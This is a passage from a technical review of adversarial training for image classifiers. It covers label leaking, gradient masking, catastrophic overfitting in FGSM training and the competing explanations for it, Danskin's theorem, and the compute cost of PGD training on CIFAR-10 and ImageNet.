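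Kurakin and colleagues found that ImageNet networks trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. They suggested that a one-step attack makes such a simple and predictable change that a network can learn to recognise it. They defined a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack uses the correct label, but misclassifies it when the attack does not. The effect disappeared with attacks that never use the correct label and with multi-step attacks, presumably because multi-step perturbations are more varied. They therefore advised against using FGSM with the correct label to measure robustness, and suggested using the network's predicted label instead.

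They also went back to the MNIST network from the 2014 paper. It leaked the most labels at a budget of 0.3, with 79 leaked on 10,000 test images. This was too few to bring the error on FGSM examples below the error on clean digits, so nobody had noticed the leaking before.

Label leaking can inflate measured accuracy, but it doesn't explain the drop to 3.0%, because that network trained on least-likely-class examples, which are made without using the correct label. Mądry and colleagues applied the term to a broader failure. They found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large budgets fitted those examples, did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. Label leaking is consistent with the first two findings but doesn't explain the third.

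### Two ways to lower the one-step loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that the one-step training objective has at least two very different solutions if the network is flexible enough. Write $x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$ for the image after the FGSM step. In the intended solution, the loss at $x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$ is low because the loss is low everywhere within the budget:

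$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx 0.$$

In the other solution, which they call degenerate, the loss is low at $x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$ but high elsewhere:

$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Suppose raising a single pixel's value by 8 levels causes an error, while lowering it by 8 is harmless. If the loss is nearly linear, it slopes upwards, so FGSM raises the pixel and causes the error. Now suppose training bends the loss slightly around the original value, so that it slopes downwards there. FGSM then lowers the pixel by 8 levels and gets a low loss. The training loss is now lower, but raising the pixel by 8 levels still causes an error.

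The degenerate solution is possible because the same weights determine the network's predictions and the strength of the attack on it. If the perturbations were fixed, changing the weights could not weaken the attack. Tramèr and colleagues based their defence on this idea, adding examples made on other, already trained networks to the training data.

They looked for the degenerate solution in the ImageNet network from Kurakin's group, using 1,000 test images. First they measured what share of the maximum loss within the budget the one-step attack reached. It was 19% on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. (The paper describes the attack as getting "within 19%" of the optimum. Read literally, the figures would mean that the attack came closer to the optimum on the adversarially trained network, so they must be shares of the maximum.) The true maximum is unknown,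 so they used the loss from a multi-step attack instead. That loss can't exceed the true maximum, so the true shares are no higher than 19% and 7%.

They also measured the cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. It fell from 0.13 in the ordinary network to 0.02 in the adversarially trained one, so the gradient had become a poorer guide to harmful changes. The average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so a flat loss around the images does not explain the fall.

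Examples made on other networks confirmed that harmful changes remained. At a budget of 16/256, the adversarially trained network had an error rate of 26.6% on one-step examples made from its own gradients and 36.3% on those made on an ordinary Inception v4. Its greater vulnerability to another network's examples is a clear sign of gradient masking. The 2014 MNIST network had shown the same pattern by a smaller margin. An ordinary Inception v3 was more vulnerable to its own examples, as expected, with 69.6% error on them and 43.8% on those from Inception v4. A one-step attack also became much stronger if it first moved the image a small random distance, away from the sharply curved region around the original.

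The degenerate solution is less of a danger at small budgets. Mądry and colleagues noted that the loss is then often linear enough for FGSM to find examples close to those from PGD. A more accurate approximation of the loss shows why:

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where the matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives and describes how the loss curves. FGSM ignores the last term. Halving the budget halves the linear term but quarters the last one, so the approximation behind FGSM improves. Experiments by Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, agree with this. On CIFAR-10, single-step and multi-step training gave almost the same robustness at budgets up to 6/255. On ImageNet, FGSM training held up at 2/255 and 4/255.

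### Catastrophic overfitting in a training log

Tramèr and colleagues studied fully trained networks, so their measurements don't show when the gradients became misleading. On CIFAR-10, the change often happens abruptly. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in 2020, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded it in detail while training a ResNet-18, a common medium-sized network, with FGSM at 8/255.

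Early in training, FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD. The average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone who measured only accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, would have thought that the network had become much more robust.

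Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated this kind of run and saved the network every 25 batches. Most of the collapse happened within 75 batches, a small part of an epoch. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, which gave some warning. Afterward, the network had 86% accuracy against a three-step PGD attack, but a ten-step attack broke it. So even a multi-step attack can miss the problem if it has too few steps.

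A slower decline in robust accuracy, called robust overfitting, also occurs late in multi-step training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion treat it as a separate problem because preventing the sudden collapse did not remove it.

The remedies that Teymourian and colleagues survey range from added randomness to adaptive step sizes, and they reflect different ideas about the cause.

### Loss of local linearity

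Since FGSM is exact only for a linear loss, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, which compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point $x + \eta$ within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\right)\right].$$

Gradient alignment is 1 for a linear loss and close to 0 if the gradients at nearby points are unrelated. The ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85 before training, which explains why FGSM worked at first. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

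Alignment and robustness fell together, so the log alone cannot show that one caused the other. A smaller experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion gives better evidence. They trained a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, and it collapsed in the same way at a budget of 10/255. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which greatly amplifies faint noise. When they set that filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. They found no single filter responsible in deep networks. Their method GradAlign, which penalises poor alignment during training, prevented the collapse in their CIFAR-10 runs.

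FGSM normally moves every pixel by the full budget, so its examples all lie at the corners of the permitted region. Wong, Rice and Kolter had suggested that a network might overfit to these corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with ten-step PGD but pushing every final perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM training. A network can therefore become robust by training on corners alone, if they are found with a multi-step attack.

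This still leaves open why the loss becomes so curved. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tried to cause the collapse deliberately. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y).$$

Each class $y$ had its own pattern $v(y)$, with values of $1$ and $-1$, and $\beta$ set its strength. At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training did not collapse on the original images, but it did on the altered images when $\beta$ was close to the budget. Much weaker patterns made little difference, and much stronger ones were enough for robust classification by themselves. At strengths in between, a robust network had to combine the pattern with the content of the image.

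They then examined what networks learned with $\beta = 8/255$ and a budget of 6/255. Networks given ordinary training used only the patterns, while PGD-trained networks used both the patterns and the images. FGSM-trained networks also used both until about epoch 8, when their robust accuracy fell to zero and they went back to relying on the patterns. Before that point, the curvature of the loss had risen steeply under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD but ended about 100 times higher under FGSM.

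Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues concluded that combining easy and difficult features requires a more curved function, and that FGSM fails once the curvature is high enough. Robustness then no longer lowers the training loss, so the network can stop using the difficult features. To check this, they removed everything in the images that overlapped with the patterns, so that the network no longer had to combine the two kinds of features. The curvature stayed low, and training did not collapse in any of the settings.

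This is the best causal evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers produced and removed the collapse by changing only the data. The evidence from ordinary images is weaker. Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0% at 8/255, but left it at 0.0% at 16/255. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports that useful features disappear in the collapse, in this case features that several classes share.

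### A fixed step size

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) attributes the failure to the fixed size of the FGSM step. The training examples include only full-size steps, not smaller ones in the same direction. A collapsed network may classify a picture of a dog correctly when it is unchanged and after the full step, but misclassify it after half the step. The paper defines distortion as the share of images misclassified somewhere between those two points, among the images that the network classifies correctly at both.

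In a long run of random-start FGSM training at 8/255, distortion appeared at epoch 22, when robustness collapsed. It disappeared between epochs 45 and 72, when robustness returned, then came back with a second collapse from which the network never recovered. Changing the training to move each image only as far along the single-step direction as needed to cause an error prevented the collapse.

Kim and colleagues showed that checking smaller steps is one way to avoid the collapse, but not that full-size perturbations cause it. In the corner experiment, every training perturbation was full-size, yet the network stayed robust. They also argued that the direction of the attack was not at fault, but in the runs by Andriushchenko and Flammarion and by Pan, the single-step direction became almost unrelated to the PGD direction during the collapse. Full-size steps seem to be dangerous mainly when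 their direction comes from a single gradient.

Step size also matters more for some images than for others. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) trained networks on separate groups of CIFAR-10 images and raised the step size. The networks trained on groups with large gradients collapsed first. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided each batch into quarters by the network's confidence in the correct class, then raised the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 for one quarter at a time. Training stayed stable when the most confident quarter received the larger budget, but larger perturbations of low-confidence images could set off the collapse.

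Pan's measurements fit this pattern. Of the images that the network had classified robustly, about 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The median margin between the correct class score and the next highest was 1.02 for these early failures, compared with 1.62 for the others. Images close to the decision boundary therefore seem to fail first, and a step that is safe for most images can already be too large for these.

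### The backdoor explanation

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images so that the trained network gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. A related method makes data "unlearnable" by adding a pattern linked to the correct class to every training image, so that a network learns the patterns and little else. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, interpret catastrophic overfitting as a mild form of the same effect. They argue that the FGSM perturbations come to contain a pattern that identifies the class, and that the network learns to use it. This idea is close to label leaking, but is also meant to explain the loss of robustness.

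The paper's main tests trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 16/255, twice the usual limit. After FGSM training with random starts, the network had 0.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD. When training also included a penalty that pushed each perturbation away from the average for its class, which should weaken any shared trigger, accuracy under the same attack was 21.00%.

Collapsed networks also had some weights far from the typical size for their layer. Penalising these outliers gave 22.70% and kept all three runs stable, while an ordinary penalty on squared weights did not prevent the collapse. Training a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch also restored normal training, but the collapse tended to return.

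These penalties are useful, but their success is weak evidence for a trigger, because penalties unrelated to triggers also prevent the collapse. The perturbations themselves are partial evidence against one. At epoch 5, while training was stable, the perturbations for different classes were clearly distinct, but after the collapse they overlapped completely. Zhao and colleagues say that the trigger is weak and makes up only a small part of the perturbation.

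If the network relied on a trigger, it should also classify FGSM images better than clean ones. On CIFAR-100 it did, scoring 47.41% on FGSM images and 39.40% on clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it scored 76.62% on FGSM images and 80.80% on clean ones, as one would expect if the perturbation had become nearly harmless.

In the same experiments, Zhao and colleagues also trained three networks at 16/255 with GradAlign, the local-linearity penalty, and all three collapsed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reported no collapse at this perturbation size, so whether the penalty prevents collapse depends on the training set-up.

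### Weight drift

Pan studied how the weights move during the collapse. The network was again a ResNet-18 with FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and it collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights $w$ and their running average $\bar{w}$, which training updates after each batch:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w.$$

This average mainly reflects the last few thousand batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, the current weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout. (Pan recomputed the batch normalisation statistics before each test, because averaged weights with outdated statistics perform no better than guessing.)

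Pan then moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights,

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w - \bar{w}),$$

and measured the training loss and robustness along the way, with new FGSM examples at every point. Twelve pairs of checkpoints covered the period around the collapse, six before it and six after. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line. On the six lines from after the collapse, PGD accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, mostly when $\alpha$ passed 0.6 to 0.8.

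Pan's explanation follows from this contrast. Gradient descent corrects a change in the weights only if the change raises the training loss. The loss hardly changes along these lines, so training does almost nothing to bring the weights back, and they can drift until the network loses its robustness. In Tramèr and colleagues' account, by contrast, training reaches the degenerate state because doing so lowers the loss. In Pan's measurements, the collapsed weights had no lower training loss than the average.

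The loss may be less flat than it looks. Pan's training protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads 40% of the target probability evenly over all ten classes. With these targets, the loss is about 1.44 for predictions that match them exactly and 2.30 for uniform guessing. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, 7.5% of a loss of 1.8, or 0.135, is about a sixth of that range. A flat loss also fits poorly with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's log, in which accuracy under the training attack doubled during the collapse.

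Pan's argument for why the averaged weights stay robust also has a gap. It assumes that the weights drift in no preferred direction, and states that the squared size of the drift grows in proportion to the time $T$ while the squared size of the average drift shrinks as $1/T$. But the $1/T$ rule applies to the average of the individual steps. If the weights follow a random walk, their average drifts too, and its squared drift grows about a third as fast as theirs. The measurements are better evidence than this argument. In 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed in an earlier benchmark, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and not at all in the other seven.

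The weight-drift and local-linearity explanations are compatible. Pan also found that the single-step and PGD directions became unrelated, with their cosine similarity falling from 0.82 to 0.00 over the same 100 batches. Weight drift adds a reason why training doesn't repair the damage, but it doesn't explain why the weights move towards misleading gradients in the first place. The damage was also spread through the network, unlike in the four-filter network, where a single filter was at fault. Restoring the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most raised robust accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

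### Resetting the weights to their average

If the average is still robust when the current weights collapse, training can go back to it. Pan's remedy, called the guard, works as follows:

1. After each epoch, measure the current weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images.
2. Compare the result with the best so far.
3. If it is more than 8 points lower, replace the current weights with their running average and continue training.
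4. Wait at least three epochs between resets, and make no more than five in a run.

The benchmark protocol that Pan followed already takes this measurement to choose the final network, so the guard adds no gradient passes. The 8-point threshold comes from earlier runs. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every collapse it was at least 9.6 points below.

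The timing of the reset is critical. In one run, a threshold of 8 points triggered the reset in time, and the network finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 points triggered it one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the network finished with 7.94%. Resetting at epoch 18 without any measurement gave 49.99%, so the reset itself rescued the run. An older remedy, which *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reviews, switches to multi-step PGD after a collapse until robustness returns. This takes more computation, but it fits Pan's explanation, since the loss under PGD does rise when robustness is lost.

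The guard barely helps plain FGSM training, which reached 38.34% under AutoAttack with it and averaged 37.28% in the benchmark without it. With no limit on resets, the guard reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs. According to Pan, the weights in plain FGSM training drift persistently in one direction, so the average eventually follows them and each reset returns to a worse point. The guard therefore needs a training method whose average stays robust, and Pan combined it with penalties that keep the predictions on clean and adversarial images close together. Pan diagnosed the drift in plain FGSM training, but the guard works only for a method in which the drift behaves differently, so its success is limited evidence about the cause.

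The evidence that the guard works is also weak. Without it, two of four CIFAR-10 runs of the combined method collapsed, and with it none did. But the guard was triggered in only one of the four runs, three times according to the paper's text and four according to its table. The other run that had collapsed finished well without a reset. When that run collapsed without the guard, accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while accuracy on the test images fell, so the guard could not have detected the problem. Pan notes that adding measurements to the code changes the random numbers, which changes which runs collapse. This probably explains why that run did not collapse again.

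Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Pan also did four runs on CIFAR-100 and three on Tiny-ImageNet, but the guard activated in none of them.

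## Multi-step training and the cost of starting from scratch

FGSM training fails when its single gradient stops pointing towards harmful changes to the input. Mądry and colleagues reduced this risk by running a multi-step PGD attack on every training batch. The network's loss can still curve so that the first step goes in the wrong direction, but the attack computes a new gradient at each later step and can correct its direction. The extra steps require more computation, and PGD training also tends to need a larger network and more data than ordinary training.

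### PGD training, step by step

With a budget $\epsilon$, a step size $\alpha$ and $K$ attack steps, PGD training handles each batch as follows:

1. Move every image to a random point within the budget.
2. Take $K$ PGD steps of size $\alpha$ against the current network, with a new gradient pass for each.
3. Run the altered images forward with their correct labels, run backward to the weights, and update the weights.
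4. Discard the altered images and go on to the next batch.

FGSM training is the same procedure with $K = 1$, $\alpha = \epsilon$ and no random start.

Mądry and colleagues updated the weights on altered images only, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had mixed in clean ones. Mądry and colleagues also saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times per batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time training reaches it. On CIFAR-10, their seven-step training gave 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported 47% accuracy under attack for a similar network and knew of no better published result on CIFAR-10.

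### Danskin's theorem

Like FGSM training, step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s. Write $\phi(\theta)$ for the worst-case loss on one image, which is the inner maximum in the min-max objective. Suppose that exactly one perturbation, $\delta^*$, reaches this maximum, and that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is continuous. Then

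$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y).$$

A small change in the weights moves the worst perturbation $\delta^*$, but this has no first-order effect on the loss, because $\delta^*$ already maximizes the loss. So a small enough step against the gradient at the worst adversarial example lowers the worst-case loss.

Real networks don't meet these conditions. Rectified linear units have a kink at zero, where the gradient jumps, though Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. More seriously, PGD finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues suggested treating it as the true maximum over a smaller region, so that the update lowers the worst loss in that region. This guarantee is much weaker, since the loss may rise elsewhere in the perturbation budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns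 that the update can be misleading if the attack's solution is far from the best one, and notes that people usually stop the search early. FGSM training after a collapse is an extreme case, because each update lowers the loss at an almost harmless image.

The theorem also changes when several perturbations tie for the maximum. Mądry and colleagues stated that the gradient at any one of them still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, which shares a co-author (Cevher), gives a short counterexample. Let the loss be $\theta\delta$, with a single weight $\theta$ and $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. The worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ ties, and choosing $\delta = 1$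 gives a gradient of 1. A gradient descent step then makes $\theta$ negative, which raises $|\theta|$. Mądry and colleagues had proved that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction, but this doesn't follow where the worst-case loss has a kink, as $|\theta|$ does at 0.

In that example $\theta = 0$ is already the minimum, so no step could have helped. But the same thing can happen elsewhere. Suppose a network has two weights, and two perturbations tie with weight gradients of $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$. A step of size $\eta$ against the first gradient lowers the first loss by $5\eta$ but raises the second by $3\eta$, so the worst case gets worse. A step along $(-1, 0)$ would have lowered both. For ties, Danskin's theorem gives the slope of the worst-case loss in a direction $h$ as the largest slope among the tied perturbations:

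$$\phi'(\theta, h) = \max_{\delta^*} \; h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y).$$

A good direction therefore has to lower the loss for all of them.

Exact ties are probably rare in deep networks, but near-ties seem to be normal. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many starting points, the perturbations it found were about as far apart as random points in the budget, yet their losses were very similar. In the two-weight example, if the second loss starts slightly below the first, a step against the first gradient lowers the worst case only if $\eta$ is less than a third of the gap between the losses. If that gap is small, an ordinary learning rate could easily be too large.

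Latorre and colleagues built a training method on the correct form of Danskin's theorem. Early in training, networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation gained robustness faster with this method than with PGD training. PGD training did better in networks with rectified linear units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues said that current theory could not explain why. The case for PGD training is therefore mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also justifies the method by its results, though it acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply.

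### Why the attack must run throughout training

Danskin's theorem concerns the worst perturbation for the current weights, and each update changes those weights. Attacking every training image once and training on the saved results would take much less computation, but the saved perturbations would soon be out of date.

Transfer experiments by Mądry and colleagues suggest how much this matters. Seven-step attacks cut their robust CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 50.0% when computed from its own gradients, but only to 86.0% when computed from those of a normally trained copy. Attacks computed on an FGSM-trained copy left accuracy at 86.3%, and even those computed on a smaller PGD-trained network left it at 72.1%. Preparing attacks in advance on a normally trained network would therefore mean training on images that are nearly harmless to a robust one. However, these tests compared finished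 networks and didn't measure how quickly a perturbation loses its effect during training. It may stay useful for a few updates.

Training itself also provides some evidence, since Tramèr and colleagues trained their defence on adversarial examples made on other networks. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) list its accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attacks as 1.3%, compared with 0.7% for ordinary training. The defence was trained with single-step attacks, so the fixed source networks may not be the only reason it failed.

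### Counting gradient passes

Ordinary training needs one gradient pass per batch. FGSM training needs two: one to find the perturbation and one to update the weights. PGD training with $K$ steps needs $K + 1$, so the seven-step recipe needs eight. Training on the clean version of every image as well can add another. Some papers don't count the weight update and report that PGD training takes $K$ times as much computation as ordinary training. This omission is negligible at 30 steps but halves the estimate at one step.

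*Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) timed three methods on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of GPU and the same network. One of them computes the gradients for both the pixels and the weights in a single pass, so it can stand in for ordinary training here.

| Method | Passes per batch | Seconds per epoch | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass method | 1 | 13.08 | 1.00 |
| Random-start FGSM training | 2 | 25.36 | 1.94 |
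| Seven-step PGD training | 8 | 104.94 | 8.02 |

The times are very close to the predicted ratio of 1 : 2 : 8.

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, also give the count as roughly $K + 1$, but their timings are somewhat lower. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes and seven-step PGD training took 5,418, or 6.9 times as long. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training took 811 minutes, two-step training 2,053 and seven-step training 5,157. The five extra steps added 3,104 minutes, or about 621 each. Subtracting two such steps from the two-step time leaves 811 minutes, the same as ordinary training. So the time grew linearly with the number of steps, but each attack step took only about 77% as long as an ordinary training pass.

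A likely reason is that an attack step needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights, and software that skips the weight gradients saves part of the backward pass. The number of passes is therefore a good guide to training time, but it can overstate it by about a fifth. The ratio also varies with the set-up. In 2026, Pan and Yao timed PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 6,954 seconds and FGSM training at 1,996 seconds.

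The number of passes per batch is only one factor in the total:

$$\text{training time} \approx \text{epochs} \times \text{batches per epoch} \times (K + 1) \times \text{time per pass}.$$

A larger network raises the time per pass, and more data raises the number of batches. Tuning repeats the whole calculation for every run.

### Larger networks

Robust training generally needs a more complicated decision boundary than ordinary training, because it has to separate by class the whole box of permitted changes around each training image, rather than just the images themselves. Mądry and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide. The PGD column gives accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack.

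| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points and robust accuracy by only 2.1. With ordinary training, it raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points. So the extra width mostly reduced the clean accuracy lost to PGD training, and FGSM training still failed on the larger network.

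The effect was stronger on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues started with a network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Small networks that could learn the digits under ordinary training gave every image the same label under PGD training.

A wider network takes more computation to train. The number of multiplications in a convolutional layer is proportional to its number of input channels times its number of output channels, so making both ten times as large means about a hundred times as many multiplications in most layers. Training time grows by less than that if the smaller network left part of the GPU idle. PGD training runs the larger network eight times per batch.

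### More training data

Schmidt and colleagues' wide network fitted its CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so it overfitted mainly in robustness. They suspected that 50,000 training images might be too few.

They proved that a gap of this kind can exist whatever the training method. In their main model, an image has $d$ pixel values and a label $y$ of $1$ or $-1$. The image is $y\mu$ plus random noise, where $\mu$ is an unknown pattern with values of size about 1. The noise in each pixel has a standard deviation $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$, so for large images it hides the pattern almost completely. A single training image $x$ with label $y$ is still enough for 99% clean accuracy, because a classifier with weights $yx$ adds up the faint signal over all the pixels.

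The attacker can lower a linear score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, as with logistic regression, and noisy weights make this sum large. Suppose the classifier averages $n$ training images, each multiplied by its label. The noise in each weight shrinks to about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so while noise dominates the weights, the attacker can lower the score by about $\epsilon d \sigma / \sqrt{n}$. The score for a clean image is about $d$. The classifier therefore withstands the attack roughly when

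$$\frac{\epsilon d \sigma}{\sqrt{n}} < d, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \epsilon^2 \sigma^2 \propto \epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}.$$

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better. With fewer than a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ images, any classifier's robust accuracy is close to 50%, the accuracy of always guessing one class. For CIFAR-10 images, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. CIFAR-10 doesn't necessarily need 55 times as many images, though, because the constants are unknown and real photographs are not a pattern plus noise.

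The gap depends heavily on the data. In a second model, every pixel is either $-1$ or $1$. Linear classifiers again need many more images to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each altered pixel back to $-1$ or $1$ removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single training image is again enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of digits needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues had found that their PGD-trained MNIST network learned to threshold without an added layer. It used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each as a simple threshold.

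In experiments with subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Schmidt and colleagues consistently needed more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes later theory for other mixtures of bell curves, in which robust learning needs at least as many images as ordinary learning, and how many more depends on the distribution.

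Additional images take effort to collect, and each one adds $K + 1$ passes to every epoch. Training with seven-step PGD on a dataset ten times as large takes 80 times as many passes per epoch as ordinary training on the original data.

### Epochs and tuning

The original PGD code for CIFAR-10 trains for 205 epochs. At 1,456 seconds per epoch on Wong and colleagues' GPU, a full run took about 83 hours. They trained a smaller network with seven-step PGD and reached 45% robust accuracy in 10 epochs, which took 17.5 minutes. This run used about 20 times fewer epochs, and each epoch was about 14 times faster because of the smaller network and lower-precision arithmetic.

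The number of epochs fell mainly because of a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero. Most of the 205 epochs therefore came from the old training schedule, and PGD training does not require them. Extra epochs can still help, though robust overfitting limits how long a run can usefully be. A longer run of 68.8 minutes reached 50.69% accuracy under a 50-step attack with ten restarts.

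All these figures are for a single run with settings that already work, and finding such settings takes more runs. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, found that the success of adversarial training depends on a few settings, and that no single choice works everywhere. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, tried 19,208 configurations across three networks, which took about 50,000 GPU-hours, or an average of 2.6 GPU-hours each. Their training had an ordinary phase and an adversarial phase, and choosing separate settings for each phase cut the error by up to 80% on clean images and up to 43% on adversarial ones.

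That study was exhaustive, and an ordinary project would try far fewer configurations. But even 20 runs take 20 times as much compute as one, and each run needs eight passes per batch. Mendes and colleagues suggest doing much of the search with a faster form of adversarial training, because its results correlated strongly with those of the slower methods.

### PGD training on ImageNet

ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and the images are much larger. Kannan and colleagues were the first to run PGD training on it. They trained Inception v3 on 53 machines with one Nvidia P100 GPU each, while another 17 servers without GPUs stored and updated the weights. Each update combined gradients from 50 of the machines, which processed 32 images apiece, and the other three served as backups. Letting the machines update the weights independently had led to poor convergence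 because some gradients were out of date when they arrived. Training took about six days, or roughly 320 GPU-days.

They tested networks with a range of attacks, using up to ten steps and perturbations of up to 16/255, and recorded each network's lowest accuracy. PGD training with clean images mixed in reached only 3.9%, compared with 1.5% for the earlier single-step network of Kurakin and colleagues. Adding a penalty that kept the scores for clean and altered images close together raised this to 27.9%, but Wong and colleagues list that method among the defences that stronger attacks later defeated.

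Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, used a longer attack and more GPUs. They trained for 110 epochs on altered images only, in batches of 4,096 on 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs. The attack took 30 steps of one brightness level each and could change a pixel by at most 16 levels in total. Training took about 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and about 52 for the deeper ResNet-152, or roughly 4,900 and 6,700 GPU-hours. Judging by the number of forward and backward passes, ordinary training of the ResNet-101 on the same machines would have taken little more than an hour.

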